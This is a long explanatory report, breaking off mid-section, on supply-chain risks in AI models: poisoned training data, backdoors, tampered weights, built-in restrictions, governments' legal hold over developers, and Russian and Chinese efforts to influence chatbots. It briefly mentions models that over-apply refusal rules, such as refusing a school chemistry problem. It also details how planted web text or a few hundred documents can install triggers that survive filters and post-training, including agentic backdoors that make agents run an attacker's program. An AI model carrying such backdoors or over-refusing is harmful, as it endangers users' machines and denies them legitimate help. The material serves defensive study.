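# Supply-chain risk in AI models: poisoned training data, built-in restrictions and governments' legal hold over developers

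## What is a supply-chain risk in an AI model?

A product's supply chain consists of its materials and parts, and the firms and people who handle them before the product reaches the buyer. A supply-chain risk is the chance that someone in that chain puts something into the product that the buyer would not have accepted, or keeps some control over it after the sale. Governments and companies have long managed such risks in computing, mostly by vetting hardware makers and the software libraries that programmers borrow code from. AI models carry the same kind of risk, but they are unusual products because companies make them largely out of other people's writing, and even the makers cannot fully inspect them.

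Most of the concern is about large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who can influence the weights, even indirectly, can influence the answers of every copy of the model.

### One model, from web pages to a coding tool

In March 2026 the US company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to VentureBeat. The steps from raw text to Composer 2 include most of the points at which somebody could interfere with a model.

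Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers text, mostly from the web, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, its error on that prediction is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3; at a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.1. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the underlying language model, Kimi K2, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and that Moonshot later trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need over 80,000 years to read the first 15 trillion, so software has to do nearly all of the vetting.

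Outsiders can tamper with a model's training data without access to the developer's computers. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes attackers who plant material on web pages that a developer's crawler will later collect. A firm that supplies ready-made datasets is better placed to tamper, since it controls whole files and their labels. Inside the developer, an employee with write access to the storage can alter the data, and so can a compromised software package in the cleaning process. Developers also choose how much of each source the model sees, and the Coalition gives the example of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. Someone who changed those shares could bias a model without adding any fake documents.

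A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it how to answer, what to refuse and how to carry out tasks. Developers usually start with examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Moonshot used both for K2.5. The developer's choices matter most at this stage, because its staff pick the examples and write the scoring rules, and few outsiders see either. They can train a model to decline questions about weapons, steer away from a political subject or favour one company's products. An employee with the right access could do the same secretly, and a government with power over the developer could try to require it.

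The weights are stored as very large files between stages, and a different team usually handles each stage. The Coalition warns that lax permissions on that storage would let a malicious insider change the weights directly, and every application built on them would inherit the change.

Moonshot then published the weights of K2.5, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and retrain. The files are in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* collection on Hugging Face, the main public library for models. Publication also lets other people interfere with what users download. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, describes attackers who take over a supplier's account, upload a fake model under a well-known name, or offer a small add-on file that changes the model once a user merges it. OWASP also cites a real case, PoisonGPT, whose makers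 edited a model's weights to make it spread misinformation and got it past Hugging Face's safety features.

Cursor carried out the last step. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company chose its base model. Cursor considered how efficiently each candidate would run and tested its coding knowledge, its ability to keep track of state and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. These tests measure skill, so a model with unwanted behaviour outside coding could pass all of them. Cursor then gave K2.5 more pretraining, mostly on code, and updated all its weights through reinforcement learning on software tasks. The result is a derivative model made by two developers in two countries.

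Cursor's launch post did not name Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* noted. VentureBeat reported that within hours an outside developer had routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and found the model's identifier in it. Moonshot confirmed the link in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), calling it an authorised commercial partnership, and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* later named the base model on Cursor's own site. Failing to label a component is different from including a harmful one, but a buyer who does not know that a component exists cannot ask about it. Cursor's disclosure is still incomplete. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the extra training data for the successor, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

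### Why weights do not read like source code

To make an ordinary program misbehave on a certain date, a programmer has to write one line of code that checks the date and another that does the damage. A patient reviewer with the source code can find both lines.

A language model's software turns incoming text into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic using the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token. That software is fairly short, and anyone competent can review it. The difference between a sound model and a compromised one lies in the weights, and K2.5 has 1.04 trillion of them, of which about 32 billion are used to produce any one token. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model's knowledge is spread across all these connections rather than stored at a particular place in memory. Each weight contributes to many unrelated answers, so a reader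 can learn almost nothing from its value. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and expects little assurance from static inspection, which means examining the file without running it. Researchers have partial methods for looking inside a network, but a buyer mostly has to run the model and watch what it does, which covers only the inputs the buyer thinks to try.

### The official classification, and risks that arise in use

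The closest thing to an agreed official list of these risks is guidance that the Australian government issued in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also circulates as NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The agencies group the risks by component under five headings.

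| Heading | Risks the agencies place under it |
|---|---|
| AI data | Poor or biased data; deliberate poisoning; extraction of private training data from a model |
| Machine learning models | Malicious code in the model file; poisoning of the model itself, including backdoors; malware hidden among the weights; inputs designed to evade a model used for security |
| AI software | Vulnerable or counterfeit libraries |
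| Infrastructure and hardware | Weaknesses in specialised chips, their drivers and firmware; new communication protocols |
| Third-party services | A supplier's poor security; unclear division of responsibility |

Two entries under "models" sound alike but need different remedies. A model file can carry ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody opens it, so the agencies recommend file formats that hold only weights and cannot execute anything. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that makes the model act abnormally when a hidden trigger appears, though it performs normally until then. Neither a safe file format nor a checksum protects against a backdoor. A checksum is a digital fingerprint that confirms a download matches the original, so it cannot reveal changes made before publication, a limit the agencies point out for datasets.

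In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) takes a different approach and reaches a compatible view. He divides the data side of the chain into seven components, including training data, model weights and the interfaces that software uses to access a model, and checks each against existing security practice. He finds that much of the risk is familiar and can be handled with access controls, monitoring and encryption. The two clear exceptions are poisoned training data and backdoors.

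The five headings also mix risks from a model's construction with risks from its use. In an evasion attack, somebody feeds a crafted input to a model that is already running. Prompt injection also happens in use: an attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page, and the model follows it when it reads the text. OWASP lists prompt injection separately from both supply chain and poisoning. The distinction is useful because removing the malicious document ends a prompt injection, which never affected other customers, whereas a backdoor is in every customer's copy of the weights, whether or not anyone ever triggers it. The two kinds of risk still overlap, since a backdoor from training needs someone to supply its trigger in use, and the agencies note that poisoned data can itself carry instructions that a model later obeys.

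### Tainted data, built-in limits and the law behind the developer

Arguments about AI supply chains tend to run together three concerns that involve different people and need different evidence.

Adversary-influenced data is material that an outsider has placed where training will pick it up. The developer is a victim and may never find out. The eight agencies state that adversaries are already poisoning training data, though they name no case. Sherman observes that encryption and access controls are of little help. This is because the material comes in with everything else the developer chose to collect.

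A built-in restriction is a limit that the developer trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests, avoiding certain subjects or giving only one side's account of them. Developers announce many of these limits, and most buyers want some of them. But a buyer may still object to a public, lawful and well-meant limit if it interferes with what the buyer wants to do. Such an objection led to the US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

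A developer's legal obligations can create a risk even if the model's weights are flawless, because a state may have the power to make the company hand over data, alter a product or keep quiet about having done so. *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the 2026 US order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek rests partly on such obligations, and also on technical vulnerabilities and the intelligence value of the data that DeepSeek's apps collect. A law that lets a state make such demands is not evidence that it has made any, but it does mean that a developer's assurances are reliable only to the extent that the developer is free to keep them.

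The eight-nation guidance covers poisoned training data at length but has no category for built-in restrictions or governments' legal hold over developers. It advises organisations to consider ownership, because control and influence "can affect performance or bias and may change over time", and to be aware of data that may end up in a foreign location. It contains little else on either subject, and much of the political argument of 2026 has been about what it leaves out.

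### Three ways to obtain a model

How much a government's hold over the developer affects a buyer depends partly on how the buyer gets the model. Many buyers use the developer's own service, through an app or a programming interface. Their prompts then go to the developer's servers and are subject to the law that applies there, and the developer can change the model or cut off access at any time.

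Customers can also use an open-weight model on another company's servers, in which case their prompts go to that host. Microsoft offers Moonshot's model in its catalogue through Fireworks AI, a US hosting firm. Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* warns that the two companies share data and leaves customers to judge whether that suits their compliance rules. Its sections on the training cut-off date and on training, testing and validation state only that the provider has not supplied the information. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* page states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. Such hosts can answer for their own servers but can hardly vouch for how another company made the weights.

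Self-hosting means running the weights on hardware the buyer controls. Prompts can stay on site, and the developer cannot alter or withdraw the copy. However, the buyer must pay for the equipment and staff. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill about a terabyte of memory, several times what a single data-centre chip holds.

Every route gives access to the same weights, including whatever training put in them, unless a host has modified them. One route can also depend on another. Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks, and Cursor's customers accessed a model derived from it through Cursor.

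### Telling a defect from a policy or from sabotage

A model might give short, evasive answers about a particular politician because its training data held little about that person, because the developer trained it to avoid politicians and published a policy saying so, or because somebody secretly arranged it. The buyer sees the same answers in each case. The eight agencies list poor data and poisoning side by side under "AI data", and the two differ in intent, which a buyer can't see in the model's output.

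Developers also find unintended behaviour in their own models. While training Composer 2, Cursor's team noticed the model leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or using a single tool for everything. The team knew it hadn't asked for either habit because it was watching the training and knew which behaviours it had rewarded. A customer who found the same habits in the finished product would have had to guess whether they were deliberate. A published policy makes such guesses easier but doesn't settle them, because a model can learn to apply a rule more widely than its purpose requires. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about chemical weapons may also refuse a school chemistry problem, and the customer can't tell from the policy whether the developer intended that.

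After an observer sees a suspicious output, the odds that it came from sabotage rather than a defect are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio P(output | sabotage) / P(output | defect). If the output is about equally likely under both explanations, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The observer's judgment then depends mainly on their prior opinion of the developer, which probably explains some of the weight that a developer's nationality carries in these disputes.

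Some evidence can help show whether a behaviour was deliberate. A behaviour that appears only in response to one exact phrase is hard to explain by a lack of training data, and training records, internal documents or testimony can show what the developer intended. But even a very narrow trigger does not show who put it there, because an outsider, an employee or a government acting through the developer could have left the same pattern in the weights.

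## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

An outsider who wants to change a model has less access than anyone else in its supply chain. They cannot reach the developer's computers or know which web pages the developer will collect, and their text will sit among trillions of tokens that other people wrote. Researchers mostly assumed that this dilution protected models, because an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of the training data, which in a very large dataset is a very large amount of text. Experiments since 2025 have weakened that assumption, although mainly for simple behaviours, and in models much smaller than the ones companies now sell.

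### How a stranger's text becomes a behaviour

Text that an outsider plants on a web page has to survive cleaning before it reaches a training set. After a crawler fetches the page, software strips out the menus and page code, then discards the page if it looks like spam, is in the wrong language or scores badly for quality. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

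A model learns from planted text the same way it learns from any other text, such as when it learns that a certain error message tends to come before a certain fix. Suppose a few documents contain an unusual string followed by random characters. No model can predict random characters, so training reduces the error most by adjusting the weights to spread probability over the whole vocabulary whenever the string appears. After enough of these adjustments, the model writes nonsense after the string. Almost no other document contains the string, so the rest of the training data does little to reverse this.

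### Getting into the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could reliably get chosen material into a large dataset, and examined them on ten popular datasets. One targets datasets that are lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads afresh. If an address on the list has lapsed, whoever buys it decides what later users receive from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey of AI security, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60. That share is about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

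Attackers can also target Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots that developers use for training. A malicious edit can enter a snapshot if it is made just before the copy and no volunteer reverses it in time. Carlini's team conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. The team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They supplied patches that let the most popular downloading tool check whether files had changed, and proposed taking snapshots in random order or holding back new text until trusted moderators had reviewed it.

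Poisoned text that gets into a dataset may have no effect on the model, especially after post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by pretraining models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They tried to instil four behaviours, three of which needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the user's private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, favouring one product over another or a false claim over the truth, needed no trigger and was meant to affect every user who asked. The team then put each model through post-training, which included pairs of better and worse answers. Every behaviour except complying with harmful requests measurably survived. The gibberish behaviour also survived when the team cut the poison to 0.001% of tokens.

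Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a training dataset. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they drew on, so an attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of that dataset. The estimate depends heavily on the dataset. Graf and colleagues count Wikipedia as only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first may measure the amount of text rather than the number of documents, but altering Wikipedia alone would probably poison well under 0.1% of a dataset like Dolma 3.

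### The 250-document experiments

Developers normally train larger models on more data, but Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so their results could not show whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

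The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, regardless of model size. They ran each combination three times at each dose of poison, with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

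The implanted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant.

The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average error per token. An average error of about 2.3 gives a perplexity of 10, meaning that each token is about as hard to guess as one option among ten. They had each model continue 300 passages it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They judged text to be noticeably degraded if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.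 The models still wrote coherently without the trigger, so the poison had not degraded their writing in general.

In a second set of experiments, the team tested a different behaviour in a different model. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The trigger worked at similar rates in runs with the same number of poisoned examples, even though some runs included far more clean text. A similar-looking but incorrect trigger seldom caused the switch. On seven standard tests, one of the poisoned models scored within about a percentage point of the original, so a buyer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

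The pattern also held in post-training, where a contractor who supplies example answers might insert the poison. Using OpenAI's public service for customising GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time. The number was about the same whether the full set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The Pythia runs suggest why the number of poisoned examples matters. When the team put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments to learn the behaviour, and several examples in one batch contribute to a single adjustment. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data in their training sets. There has been little direct testing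 of either explanation so far.

The experiments leave out two obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so it never had to pass through a crawler or a filter, and they did not put the 72 models through realistic post-training. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Anthropic has mixed interests in the result, because it exposes a weakness that the company's own models may share but also supports the case for the safety research the company promotes.

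### A fixed number compared with a fixed percentage

Souly and colleagues give the average length of a poisoned document as 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 for each of its 13 billion parameters), so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data, or about one token in 620,000. The share was 0.0035% for the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens. The poison worked about as well in the largest model even though it was more than 20 times as diluted.

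The table compares this with the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the data, using documents of the same length. The last row does the same calculation for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Kimi K2's training data.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
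| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 1 trillion (not tested) | 15 trillion | about 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

If the success of poisoning depended on the percentage of documents that are poisoned, developers could make it harder by collecting more text. An attacker would then need 155,000 poisoned documents for the largest tested model and millions for a dataset like Kimi K2's. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, more text doesn't protect the model and may even help the attacker, because collecting more of the web means collecting from more places where a stranger can write. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow.

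That conclusion is reasonable within the range they tested, but the last row of the table extrapolates to nearly 60 times as much data as the largest experiment used, and to a model far larger than any in these studies. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew slowly with model size, for example from 250 to a few thousand, the growth would be hard to detect between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Even a few thousand documents would be a tiny fraction of the number that a fixed percentage implies.

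General damage to a model seems to depend on the share of its training data that is poisoned, whereas planting a specific behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as they corrupted a growing share ε of its training data. They defined the damage as the poisoned model's perplexity divided by the clean model's, minus one, and found that it roughly followed C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that a should equal 2 in the smooth textbook case, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they spend most of the paper trying to explain why, using datasets in which rare examples carry much of the useful information.

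The two results are compatible. A model can learn a trigger that appears only in the poisoned documents while its other predictions barely change, so a few hundred documents can install a backdoor without visibly affecting average quality. A developer who watches the overall error during training is therefore unlikely to notice the poisoned documents.

### False information without a trigger

Some poisoned data needs no trigger, because it is meant to make the model wrong about a subject for everyone who asks. Medicine has drawn the most concern. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. They found that even a small amount could produce models whose answers might endanger patients. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon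 whose team did the work, told his medical centre, NYU Langone, that the models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified data.

Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms appeared in The Pile, a large public dataset, then poisoned some of the terms and kept others as controls. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. Most of the medical terms came from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical papers, which the public cannot edit.

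Those counts are relevant to whether the 250-document result would apply to false claims. A made-up trigger has no competing text in the dataset, but a false claim about blood pressure has to outweigh a lot of accurate text, and the amount of that text grows with the dataset. An attacker might therefore need more poisoned documents for a larger dataset. A false claim about an obscure drug would have much less accurate text to outweigh. Souly and colleagues tested only behaviours with triggers, so their experiments do not settle whether the number needed would grow. The question also matters for state propaganda, which usually concerns subjects that many other people write about.

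False information is easier to find than a backdoor in one respect, because a tester only has to ask the right question, not guess a secret string. Alber and colleagues proposed automating that test with an algorithm that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which condition. Because the algorithm checks the model's answers, nobody has to find the poisoned documents first. But it only works in fields where somebody has already recorded the correct relationships, and no equivalent database exists for most political or commercial questions.

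### How much gets past the filters

Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, measured how much planted text survives when developers clean their data. A common objection to all of these experiments is that it would not survive. They estimated the chance that a comment posted by a stranger under an article or on a blog would end up in a training set, if the page were chosen at random. They replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3, without posting anything on real sites.

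The estimate has three parts. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. Software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then passed 5.5% of those pages: 28.8% got through rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses, 40.4% of the remainder got through the English-language checks, and 47.1% of what was left scored well enough for quality. Multiplying the three parts together gives

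0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference to the result.

A process that stops 99.87% of attempts would be a strong defence against an attacker who needs to poison a percentage of the training data, but it is weaker against one who needs only 250 documents. Placing 155,000 documents, or 0.1% of the largest dataset in Souly's experiments, would mean trying about 115 million pages. An attacker who needs 250 would have to try about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The filters' ability to spot an attack also explains little of the high failure rate. Most pages fail because they have no comments or because the whole page scores badly. Pages with genuine comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

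Even taken together, the two studies do not show that 250 short, fluent comments can install a backdoor. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish, while Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent English. Zhang and colleagues thought that a filter for improbable text might catch poison like Souly's. Graf's estimate also comes from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. Many sites also have protections against automated posting that an archived page does not show.

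Some kinds of cleaning remove some kinds of poison. Placing poisoned text in advertisements did not work, because an advert loads separately and its text never reaches the crawler's copy of the page. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish and mechanically repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived. Filters are designed to keep plausible prose, so this weakness will be hard to fix with better quality scores alone.

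Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could handle comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of the same page over time to see what strangers have added. These measures rely more on where text came from than on how it reads. The paper does not report how well they would work.

### What survives post-training

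Evidence conflicts on whether post-training, the other commonly cited defence, removes the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on ordinary chat and safety examples, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues had found that a similar bias persisted in larger models after longer post-training. The two studies also used different training data, and it is not clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

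Souly and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the behaviour in Pythia, and about 100 examples brought the trigger's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result is encouraging for behaviours that developers already train against, such as helping with weapons, and it fits Zhang's finding that safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests. But the researchers knew what they were trying to remove, whereas a developer unaware of a planted behaviour would have no reason to write examples that oppose it.

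The most serious result so far concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether poisoned web text can make an agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They used the published design of Alibaba's Qwen3 but trained the weights from scratch, so the results do not concern the models Alibaba released. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training, ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

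The behaviour survived all three stages. The team tested a rare trigger, which never occurs in ordinary text, and an ordinary one, made of text that could appear naturally on a particular organisation's computers. With the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With the rare trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. The poison did not lower their scores on normal tasks.

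These percentages are higher than the chance of success on a single try, because the team ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command even once. If every prompt had the same chance p of success per try, the reported rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^32, so 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per try and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The researchers argue that their measure suits the threat, since a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an attacker who wants access to any machine, but one who is after a particular machine might get only a few tries.

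The effect also fell sharply with less poison. Hu and colleagues tested the rare trigger on the largest model, with a single run at each dose. At 0.1% poison the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts, at 0.01% on 0.8%, and at 0.0005% on 1.4%. They attribute the higher rate at the lowest dose to noise. That dose was 2,500 documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish before post-training in Souly's experiments. In Hu's, it produced a harmful action after post-training on about one prompt in 70, given 32 tries. So 250 documents may not be enough to produce every behaviour an attacker might want. Hu and colleagues also kept the dataset the same size throughout, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed for a harmful action stays constant as the data grows.

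The studies also disagree about larger models, which kept more of the planted behaviour after post-training in Hu's experiments but less in Graf's. The two teams planted very different things, a command tied to a trigger and a mild general preference, and both used small models. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but they acknowledge confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. A developer could test it more cheaply by adding a harmless backdoor to a full-scale training run and checking whether it survives, an idea Zhang and colleagues endorsed in 2024.

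Hu and colleagues think the more practical defence for agents is to control what the model is allowed to do. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a command, and the user's own software can block that command, ask a person to approve it or confine the agent to a machine where it can do little harm. A buyer can take these steps without knowing anything about the training data. They don't help against a model that only gives slanted advice, because it never has to run a command.

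## Have governments influenced the data that models learn from?

The poisoning experiments involved an anonymous attacker with a few hundred documents. Governments have far greater resources, because they can own newspapers, tell other newspapers what to print and pay contractors to build websites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compiles a dataset of 118 million articles from state media. There is good evidence that some state-controlled text has entered training data and makes models' answers more favourable to the government behind it. There is also good evidence that Russian contractors want to influence chatbots, but much less that they have changed any model's weights.

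### Three routes into an answer

News reports often use "data poisoning" or "LLM grooming" for three different things.

A government may run a campaign to influence models by publishing pages that it hopes developers' crawlers or chatbots' search tools will pick up. Planning documents, instructions to staff or testimony would show that such a campaign exists, but not that it worked.

State media can also enter training data just because it is plentiful and free to copy, even if its writers weren't thinking about AI. Researchers can show this by looking for the text in open datasets, testing whether commercial models can reproduce it verbatim, and comparing models trained with and without it.

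A chatbot may also find a false page by live search. Many chatbots send the user's question to a search engine, read some of the results and write an answer from them. The page affects that answer but doesn't change the model's weights. Signs that an answer came from live search include a citation, a different answer when a tester turns off search or blocks the page, and knowledge of events too recent to be in the training data.

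A buyer can turn off live search or limit it to approved sites, but cannot do the same with what a model learned in training. The same source can, however, feed both search and training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited a pro-Russian network, and search engines and training crawlers both collect text from Wikipedia.

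### Evidence of intent

The most direct evidence of a campaign comes from leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 files that include plans for imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and think tanks. A document about Germany set a target of editing 100 articles and using them to "train" six AI platforms each month.

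Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers thought they were genuine. Bloomberg also used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) caution in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that many files name no author, so a given plan may have come from the firm, the Russian presidential administration or somewhere else.

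The files are much weaker evidence of results. Bloomberg reported that the German project had created 200,000 web pages, while Laine and colleagues describe a database containing that many, and the firm may not have published them all. "Train" probably means putting text where chatbots will find it, since neither account describes access to a developer's training process. Contractors asking for money also have a reason to exaggerate their influence.

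China's government is pursuing influence more openly. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, August 2026) reported that Beijing had launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data. A developer can decline a dataset if it knows where the data came from, but the source of text collected in a general crawl is harder to trace.

### The Pravda network

Most of the public debate has been about Pravda, a network of roughly 150 websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

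The following month NewsGuard, a company that sells information about unreliable news sources, published an audit titled *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. In it, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. They counted 3.6 million Pravda articles from 2024 and quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of his intent, but the audit measured only how the chatbots answered, not what they were trained on.

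According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, NewsGuard took 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. This produced 450 answers. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda sites directly.

NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the articles through live search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) restated this as a claim that the articles had entered the models' training data. NewsGuard's audit could not show that, because a false answer looks the same whether the chatbot learned the claim in training or found it in a search.

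Researchers at Manchester, Bern and King's College London got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

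The team attributed the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented or copied it. The team argued that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, but they appeared only in answers about narrow claims.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

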